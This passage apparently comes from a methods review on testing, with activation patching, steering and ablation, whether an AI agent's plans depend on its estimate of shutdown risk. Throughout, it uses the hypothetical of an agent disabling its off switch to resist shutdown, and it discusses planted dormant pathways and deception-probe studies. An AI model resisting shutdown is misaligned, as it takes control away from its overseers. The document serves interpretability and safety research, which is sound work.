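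Their best argument uses the toy network. Part of the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is also disconnected, because adding (0, −0.4, 0.8) to the activation leaves the output unchanged. Patching along what remains after removing that part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject the one neuron that everyone agrees is responsible for the output.

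This depends on how the remainder is scaled. Its length is only 0.45, and Wu and colleagues leave it unchanged. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one, which they expect to make the problem worse. Rescaling actually brings the output back to 5, but it also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because a single output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, so it looks better than the genuine neuron. Neither version of the check works in a network this small. The check is more informative in GPT-2, whose block outputs 768 numbers, but researchers should not rely on it alone.

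Wu and colleagues also doubt the language-model evidence. Patching along the feed-forward direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a drop in confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a 50% fall in preference. That is true, but GPT-2's preference was typically about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log-odds would bring it to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three such components together would change the answer.

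The criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger model, GPT2-XL, place one landmark in another's city, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the other prompt's answer, and would probably not work for any other fact.

The two sides disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and a later version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Both sides accept the algebra and find the name-position record in the residual stream after layer 8. They still disagree about how to describe a direction whose effect disappears when the whole activation is copied. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two meaningful parts that cancel out, but they think this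 is unlikely to happen in block after block, and even when the weights are random.

The choice between these descriptions matters less for a shutdown experiment than it may seem. If two parts of a block respond to shutdown risk but their effects always cancel, the block does not make the agent's plan vary with that risk. A patch that changes only one part stops the effects from cancelling. The result may reveal something about the network, but it is not evidence that the plan depends on shutdown risk in ordinary runs.

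### Harmless and pernicious departures

Interventions often produce unnatural activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with natural activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. The study also compared natural and altered activations for DAS, difference-of-means patching and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, and found that all three methods shifted the activations away from the natural ones.

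A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and W*v* = 0, then W(h + *v*) = Wh, so adding *v* changes nothing downstream. A shift along a direction that later layers use can also be harmless. For example, if those layers use only the sign of a shutdown reading, a patched value of 12 has the same effect as a natural value of 8.

Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. The model may then give the predicted answer through a mechanism it does not normally use. It may also change in ways the test does not reveal. For example, a patched agent might save its work as predicted but behave differently on an untested task. In the three-neuron planner, the change in the first neuron is harmless and the change in the second is pernicious.

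Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Operators who want to know whether steering can stop an agent from disabling its off switch may not mind if the steering works through a dormant pathway, but researchers who claim that the agent's plans depend on its shutdown estimate have to rule that out. Grant and colleagues suggest adding a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. The penalty applies to harmless and harmful shifts alike, so it doesn't help researchers tell them apart.

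### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding dormant pathways to four pretrained models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". Each added unit computed

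ReLU(*u* · *x* − *b*),

where *x* is the input to a later feed-forward block and *u* is a direction. They set the threshold *b* slightly above the largest value of *u* · *x* on any test prompt. The units were therefore silent on every prompt and left the models' answers unchanged, but an intervention that pushed *x* past the threshold could activate them.

They then ran about 1.4 million interventions. They could rerun each one with the planted units switched off, so they knew exactly how much of every decision came from the pathways.

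DAS found the pathways readily. On the pronoun task, when the pathways worked through visibly unusual activity in single neurons, they supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On verb agreement, where the natural signal was stronger, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Because Liu and Chen made the pathways easy to exploit, these figures measure how vulnerable the method is rather than how common the problem is.

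Directions trained before the planted pathways existed were vulnerable too. When Liu and Chen applied them at up to four times the normal size of a patch, the pathways dominated 39–63% of the successes on the pronoun task in the two Pythia models. The same risk applies to steering, because researchers often push activations well beyond the values that prompts produce.

#### How well the detection test worked

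After an intervention, Liu and Chen's test clamps each later feed-forward neuron to the range it has in natural runs that end in the same answer, then measures how much the decision margin falls. The score is that drop divided by a typical natural margin. If the typical margin is 4, and clamping reduces a patched run's margin from 5 to 1, the score is 1.

| How the planted pathway acts | AUROC for detecting successes that depend on it |
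|---|---|
| At least some neurons leave their natural range | 0.82–1.00 |
| Every neuron stays in range, but the combination is unusual; three larger models | 0.39–0.70 |

A more elaborate version, which first moves each layer's activation toward similar natural ones, scored 0.73–0.85 on the second kind of pathway in most of the larger models' tests, but did no better than guessing on Qwen's pronoun task (0.48). The first kind is also easy to detect because it involves unusual activity in single neurons, which is what the test measures.

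Measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones is a much worse way to detect successes that come from the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21–0.46, below chance, so the wrong-mechanism successes were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger change. An intervention that looks natural where researchers apply it can still have unnatural effects later in the model's computation.

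Liu and Chen added a training penalty for unusual downstream activity to DAS on the pronoun task in GPT-2. Without the penalty, at least 98.5% of DAS's successes came mainly from the planted pathways. With it, under 5% did, and the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the part of the activation that carried the natural signal. Fewer interventions then succeeded, but at least 92% of those successes still came mainly from the planted pathways.

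#### Models without planted pathways

The results for unmodified models are mostly reassuring, since at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity in any model or task. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the natural direction and the largest few components of the activations, the exception was Qwen, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement relied heavily on such activity.

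In models with planted pathways, the measure behind this evidence detected 80–94% of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The measure also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it could completely miss a dormant pathway that works through attention or affects an agent's plan several sentences later.

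### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

A direction is only part of an activation, so one might expect copying along it to have a smaller effect than copying everything. Yet trained directions often have a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain this with a short calculation. Let Δ be the difference between two runs' activations at one place, and let *w* be the gradient of the output there. To first order,

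effect of copying along *d* = (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ), and effect of copying everything = *w* · Δ.

If researchers split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying along each direction add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the shutdown example, Δ is (8, 0, 0) and *w* is (0, 2, 1), so copying the whole activation has an effect of 0. Copying along (0.71, 0.71, 0) has an effect of 8, copying along (0.71, −0.71, 0) has an effect of −8, and copying the third neuron has no effect.

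The training objective determines which part researchers find. DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so training favors directions with the largest effects. To first order, if all pairs of prompts share one output direction at an angle θ to the average change in activation, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ).

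This equals 1 at 0°, but about 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle in tasks with two possible answers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the explanation in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first worked at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. They then trained from the same starting points with a squared error that targeted the true effect, and the median difference from it was only 3.0%. Only the objective had changed, so it must account for most of the excess.

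In six smaller models, copying only the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At a verb in one movie review, copying the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of changing the whole review, while copying the direction produced 86%. At 4,300 places, copying the direction changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the direction's total excess effect over the whole activation across all places, so a patch can also work by making later words attend more to the patched word than they normally would.

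Changing the shutdown estimate alone can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation, and this excess is not always an artifact. Suppose a high-risk prompt makes the agent expect shutdown, which inclines it to disable the switch, but also tells it that its operators disapprove, which inclines it to stop. Copying the whole activation transfers both influences and may change nothing, even if the shutdown estimate has a real effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether a second influence of this kind explained the excess in sentences where both the noun and its number had changed. The excess remained when only the number changed. Shutdown prompts may influence the agent in many more ways, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the prompts are matched.

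#### The reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place:

1. Measure the effect of the learned direction.
2. Copy the whole activation there, both alone and together with the activation at one other part of the text in the same layer. Take the larger of the effect alone and the effect it adds to the other part's.
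3. If this whole-activation effect is reliably above zero, report the learned effect as a multiple of it. Anything above 1 is an excess.
4. If it isn't, but the learned effect is reliably larger than both it and zero, report the place as "off-route". The direction can change the output from there, but there is no clear evidence that the model's own activity does.

They also repeat the measurement with attention held fixed and report how much of the learned effect disappears. The comparison distinguishes effects that an intervention can create from those the model produces on these inputs. It uses only ordinary runs of the model, so it remains valid where the first-order calculation is inaccurate.

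### Mappings that can fit anything

Researchers sometimes want to show that an agent follows a whole procedure, such as "estimate the risk of shutdown, compare it with a threshold, then choose a plan". In causal abstraction, which formalizes this idea, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable and changing the corresponding activations have the same effect. DAS looks for such a mapping, normally a linear one.

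Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, so this test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs, and that some activation at each layer would produce each possible output. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying the input from the activation, working out what the algorithm would do, and choosing an activation that makes the network produce the same output.

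An agent might ignore shutdown and always carry on. An algorithm could behave the same way in ordinary runs but disable the shutdown switch whenever someone changes the algorithm's internal shutdown estimate. According to the theorem, there is a mapping under which the agent implements this algorithm perfectly, even though the agent's plans never depend on shutdown.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such mappings. Non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on the task of completing sentences with the right name, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained. The mappings for this task failed when the test sentences used names absent from training, so testing on new material exposes at least some of them.

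The theorem does not apply if the mapping is restricted to linear functions, but a linear search may miss a non-linear representation of shutdown risk. Linear mappings can also create effects that the model does not normally produce. The directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 were linear, and Sutter and colleagues report linear mappings that were more accurate than the network itself.

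### What a shutdown experiment needs

Researchers should choose the shutdown direction using a method that does not reward changes in the plan. Makelov and colleagues' results support looking for the direction in the residual stream, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's support computing it from differences in stated risk. If researchers train a direction on plans, they should train it to match the effect of copying the whole activation rather than to maximize the effect.

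Researchers should then report the effect of copying the whole activation alongside the effect of copying only along the shutdown direction. In the earlier example, the agent saves its work in 20% of runs at a 10% risk and 80% at a 90% risk. If copying the whole activation from the high-risk run raises the rate to 80%, and copying only along the shutdown direction raises it to 95%, the extra 15 points need another explanation. If copying the whole activation leaves the rate at 20% but copying along the shutdown direction raises it to 80%, the increase is no evidence that the agent normally relies on its estimate, unless researchers can identify something else in the high-risk prompt that counteracts the increase.

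Steering results are harder to interpret, because steering is most useful when prompts fail to move the agent's estimate far enough. Suppose an agent doubts every warning, so its estimate never exceeds 8%, and it starts disabling its switch only when researchers steer the estimate to 30%. The agent may normally disable its switch once its estimate is high enough, or the steering may have activated a dormant pathway. The best way to tell is to find evidence of shutdown convincing enough to raise the estimate to 30% without steering, and see whether the plan changes. Until someone does this, the result shows only that steering can change the agent's plan. Grant and colleagues' distinction allows that narrower claim even if steering produces activations that don't normally occur.

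Liu and Chen's study is a reason to test downstream effects, because an intervention can create a false effect even when activations at the point of intervention are close to natural ones. Researchers could clamp later neurons to their natural ranges and check whether the plan still changes. They could also plant a dormant pathway in a copy of the agent and check whether their test detects it, which would show what kinds of false effect they can catch.

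Sutter and colleagues' proof rules out using unrestricted mappings as evidence about how an agent plans. Researchers should state in advance how complex a mapping they will allow, then test it on shutdown scenarios with new tasks, operators and reasons for shutdown. They should also run the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If that copy's plans appear to depend on estimated shutdown risk, the procedure itself has created the dependence.

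## Why a missing effect may be misleading

A test can miss a dependence that exists. If researchers change an agent's shutdown estimate and see no change in its plan, the agent may be indifferent to shutdown. But the intervention may also have been too small to reach the threshold at which the plan would change, or it may have missed the part of the network that produces the plan. The plan may also have changed in a way the analysis overlooked.

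### The wrong layer, position or strength

The layer where a concept is easiest to read can be a poor place to steer. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted their pain direction at a layer where the vector was only about 10% as long as a typical activation. They judged that adding it there would have no effect, because the model had done most of its computation by that layer, so they added it at an earlier layer where the ratio was about 60%. Token position also matters, since steering one token too late had no effect in the confidence study of Gemma 3 27B.

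A null result at one steering strength is also weak evidence about other strengths. When Tagliabue and colleagues halved their usual strength, most of the model's choices stayed within a few points of the unsteered rates. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes steering a model along a direction that encodes the truth, in episodes where the model always answered falsely. The steered model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 episodes at each of four strengths, which rules out an effect above 0.3 percentage points at those strengths. But the strongest push was only 8.6% of a typical activation's length, so stronger steering might still have an effect.

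To guard against these mistakes, researchers can first give the agent the instruction proposed earlier, to save work whenever shutdown risk exceeds 30%, and find a layer, position and strength at which steering changes how often it saves. They can then run the main test with the same settings but without the instruction.

### A readable copy that does not affect the plan

Even at the right layer, a probe may find a copy of the estimate that plays no part in planning. Yap's risk-calibration direction may be an example, since a probe read it well but steering along it did not make the agent bolder. Different directions can also give equally accurate readings. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights and contrastive directions had clearly different geometry but distinguished three types of medical failure with almost equal accuracy (51.2%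 and 51.5%, where guessing gives about a third). Accuracy therefore could not show which of them to steer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a probe reads from what a model uses. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False", and used a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They split the activations into SAE features and ranked these once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed equally large groups of features.

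| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27%, depending on the number removed | 0.05 |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 0.24 |
| Random | 1% | Not compared here |

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading most but changed few answers. In a shutdown study, this would look like a successful manipulation check with no change in the plan. However, the shared and probe-only features are less distinct than the table suggests. On statements not used in the rankings, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

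Part of the problem is that a feature can align with a probe without being active, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. Researchers studying shutdown could likewise choose features that are active in their scenarios, track the stated risk and affect the plan, then test those features on new scenarios.

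#### Directions that steer backwards

Some directions detect a concept well but make the model express it less when researchers add them to its activations. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in attention heads in all three models they tested and for all five concepts, including corrigibility and myopia. Attention heads are the separate units that make up an attention block. For example, one direction in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

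A popular method steers many of the attention heads that best detect a concept at once, so some of them may work against the others. Torop and colleagues checked whether steering each head raised or lowered later heads' measurements of the concept, and reversed the steering direction for heads that lowered them. This improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments. The check classified 81% of their selected directions correctly, so it is a useful screen, but it does not replace steering each head separately and observing whether the plan changes.

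### Information that survives removal

Ablation can fail to remove information because the model also holds it elsewhere. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with information about which language a problem was written in. They gave four models the same math problems in eleven languages, found the ten directions that best separated the languages' average activations, and removed those directions. In three of the models, a classifier trained before the removal then identified the language only 24–36% of the time. When they trained a new classifier on the altered activations, it was right more than 99.7% of the time.

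Researchers studying shutdown risk would make the same mistake if they relied on their original probe. Its accuracy would collapse, and they might conclude that they had erased the estimate. Training a new probe after the removal would expose the error, but it would not show whether the agent uses the surviving information. Punglia and colleagues did not test this for language, because they altered each layer in isolation.

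Removing only part of the component along a direction is an even weaker intervention. If researchers subtract half of it, the remaining half still differs between high and low risk, and a later layer can recover the original value by doubling it.

A linear probe can also miss risk information that remains after erasure. Suppose low-risk prompts give readings of 1 or −1 along some direction, equally often, and high-risk prompts give 3 or −3. Both groups average zero, so a difference of means finds nothing, and no single cutoff separates them. But two neurons in a later layer can compute the reading's absolute value, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and so recover the risk exactly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) explains that linear erasure methods can come with proofs but leave such codes in place, while most nonlinear methods remove more but cannot guarantee that the information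 is gone. Training a small neural network as the second probe would help detect a nonlinear code, as long as control tasks rule out memorization.

### Self-repair

A network can also compensate for the removal of a component. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads and ordinary text, and found that the amount of compensation varied between heads. These results suggest that ablation can make an important component look unimportant.

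Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict, and found that the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

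E(λ) = own + γλ.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, of which 68 responded reliably to the core. In 52 of these, which they call counterweights, γ was negative, so the unit worked against the core even in ordinary runs. Weakening the core also weakens the counterweights' opposition, which looks like a repair although nothing new has switched on. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the units' contributions at other strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

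Suppose a neuron carrying the shutdown estimate adds 5 to an agent's preference for disabling its off switch, and a counterweight driven by that neuron subtracts 3. Deleting the neuron removes both effects, so the preference falls by only 2. This correctly measures the plan's dependence on the estimate, because 2 is what the estimate contributed in ordinary runs. A researcher who expected a fall of 5 might wrongly think that self-repair had hidden the rest.

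A true backup would be more misleading. If a second neuron holds the same estimate but acts only when the first is missing, deleting the first doesn't change the plan, even though the plan depends on the estimate throughout. Ahmad and colleagues' results make this less likely where their law holds, but they tested only one-word verdicts, so a planning agent could still have backups. Researchers can look for them by measuring the estimate at later layers after an ablation, then removing any surviving copies together with the first.

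Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows how far ablating to zero can overshoot. In the earlier example, the readings were 4 at a 10% risk and 8 at a 90% risk. The midpoint is 6, so for the high-risk prompt λ = (reading − 6)/2. Setting the reading to zero gives λ = −3, three times as far from the midpoint as the real low-risk reading, which gives λ = −1. By copying readings from prompts at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, researchers could choose values of λ within the natural range.

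### When a model corrects itself under steering

A large model sometimes visibly recovers from steering in its output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward an unrelated subject. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began an answer about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, although the steering continued.

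With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in under 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in any of 7,892 responses.

The researchers found 26 SAE features associated with these corrections by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one. Ablating all 26 cut the share of responses with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections. However, about half of the 26 features were more active in on-topic text, so the set is not a simple detector of steering.

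Much of the recovery seems to come from rereading. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under continued steering, the model's text scored 54.5 for relevance after its own correction, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage supplied by the researchers, and 8.7 with no passage.

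These results do not suggest that a model steered on shutdown risk would usually undo the change. If steering would otherwise raise the rate of saving work by 50 percentage points, and 3.8% of runs cancelled the effect completely, the rate would still rise by about 48 points. However, the 3.8% figure includes only runs in which the model said it was starting over, and nobody has reliably measured how often models recover without saying so.

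An agent may also find an altered shutdown estimate harder to notice than a digression about body positions. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract features because models struggle to recognize steering with them as abnormal, and a high shutdown estimate would not look off-topic in a scenario about shutdown. But an agent that writes "shutdown is almost certain" may reread in its prompt that the risk is 10% and correct itself. Prompts may encourage such corrections, since telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

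The researchers have not tested steering on safety-related concepts, so their results are not evidence that models resist steering to protect themselves. A shutdown study can check whether the agent recovers from steering by looking for corrections in the transcripts and by asking for its estimate of shutdown risk at several points in copies of the run. If the estimate rises at first but has returned to normal by the time the agent chooses its plan, an unchanged plan is not evidence that the agent is indifferent to shutdown.

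### Nothing to remove

Removing a direction reveals little when the behavior is already absent, as the pain ablations by Tagliabue and colleagues showed. They tested models on 100 hostile conversations, which included gaslighting, insults and repeated rejection. Even before the ablation, the models mostly agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no feelings.

The ablation noticeably changed only one model, Gemma 2 2B Instruct. Removing both versions of its pain direction made it treat hostility as a joke in 26 of 100 replies. It never did this before the ablation or when a fear, negative-emotion or random direction was removed instead. A count of distressed replies would have missed this change, because the ablation introduced a new kind of reply.

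If an agent continues its task at every stated risk of shutdown, researchers have to raise its internal estimate of shutdown risk instead of removing it. They also have to record other changes in its behavior, such as saving work or asking questions.

### Effects that cancel out

Steering can have a large effect in each scenario but none on average if the effects go in opposite directions and cancel out. Torop and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which steering pushed between 3% and 50% of examples the wrong way, depending on the model, dataset and layer. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied why this happens, using 36 sets of two-choice questions given to Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when activations for the two answers were well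 separated along the vector's direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behavior.

Even if the direction captured the agent's shutdown estimate perfectly, raising that estimate could have opposite effects in different scenarios. An agent might disable its shutdown switch if the shutdown looks like an accident, but leave it alone if the operators seem to have a good reason. If the rate of disabling rises from 30% to 50% in 20 scenarios and falls from 30% to 10% in another 20, the average stays at 30% even though the estimate affected behavior in both groups.

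Looking at each scenario separately would reveal the effect. With 20 runs per scenario in each condition, the changes would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points from chance alone, and about 24 with the opposite effects in this example. Researchers can also predict in advance which scenarios should move up and which down, then score each change by whether it matched the prediction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar precaution, in which the steering direction depended on the correct answer so that opposite effects could not cancel.

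The order of the options can also hide effects. When Tagliabue and colleagues raised the steering strength by half, the rate at which the model chose to delete a user's photos fell from 95% to 40% when that option was listed first, but rose to 71% when it was listed second. Averaging the two orders would show only a moderate fall and hide the rise.

### How much a small experiment can miss

Suppose an agent disables its shutdown switch in 5% of runs without steering, and researchers run 20 trials with steering and 20 without. If the agent disables the switch in one unsteered run, as expected, it would have to do so in at least seven steered runs for the difference to be significant (*p* = 0.04 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Six would not be enough (*p* = 0.09), so researchers could report no effect despite a sixfold increase in the observed rate.

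The table shows how often the experiment would detect an increase, allowing for chance in both groups.

| True resistance rate with steering | Chance of a significant result with 20 runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 50% | 89% |

Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. To reach that here, the true rate would have to rise from 5% to about 45%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives a common shortcut for estimating the smallest effect detectable with 80% power, which is to multiply the standard error by 2.8. Here the shortcut gives about 19 percentage points, roughly half the correct figure of about 40, because it is unreliable when events are so rare.

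Decreases are even harder to detect. Even if steering toward low risk eliminated resistance entirely, the fall would be statistically significant only if at least 5 of the 20 unsteered runs showed resistance, and the probability of that is about 0.3%. If none of 20 runs shows resistance, the true rate could still be up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power would take about 435 runs per condition. The null results in the Gemma 3 12B blackmail study came from far fewer. Tagliabue and colleagues collected 808 first choices for each pair of buttons, which they estimate gave them about 80% power to detect a 10-point shift. When the agent picks from a numbered list, recording the probability of each plan would also help, because a probability can shift measurably even if the chosen plan never changes.

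### Showing that an effect is small

More runs alone do not turn a nonsignificant result into evidence of no effect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary significance test looks for evidence of a difference, and that a small enough study will find none even if a difference exists. A claim of no effect needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin stated in advance. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase as large as the margin and one to rule out an equally large decrease. At the 5% level, the difference passes if its entire 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

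Suppose the margin is 5 points and both conditions show resistance in 5% of runs. With 20 runs per condition, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way, so the test fails even though the results are identical. Passing with these results would take at least 103 runs per condition. If steering truly has no effect, an 80% chance of passing would take about 325. Even then, steering could almost double the resistance rate without exceeding the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the same 80% chance would take about 8,100 runs per condition.

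Choosing the margin after seeing the data makes it too easy to find equivalence. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing text through parts of a language model. Of 10 pairs of variants, 5 were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03. A shutdown study should set its margin before seeing the data, at the smallest change in resistance that the operators would care about.

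If nobody has set a margin, researchers can still report how large an effect the data rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a study with more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, an ordinary test would flag even trivial effects as significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats such figures as bounds rather than proof of equivalence, and calls a result inconclusive if the bound is larger than an effect that would matter.

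#### A positive control

An equivalence test can also pass because the experiment could not have changed anything. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* guards against this by including a routing method that did perform differently. That method's loss was 0.033 lower than the best other variant's, and the confidence interval excluded zero, so the measurements were sensitive enough to detect a difference.

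In a shutdown study, the manipulation check can serve as a positive control. To support a finding of no effect, the agent's reported estimate has to change while the plan stays within the margin. Researchers should set a minimum change for the estimate in advance, as they do with the margin for the plan.

The reported estimate may still come from a copy that the agent does not use for planning. The instruction to save work when the risk exceeds 30% provides a second control, because it requires the agent to base its plan on the estimate. This control works best in new scenarios, since the researchers chose the steering settings to make the instruction succeed in the old ones. If steering changes the reported estimate but not how often the instructed agent saves its work, the agent probably does not use the altered copy for planning, and the unchanged plan in the main test is not evidence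 that the agent is indifferent to shutdown.
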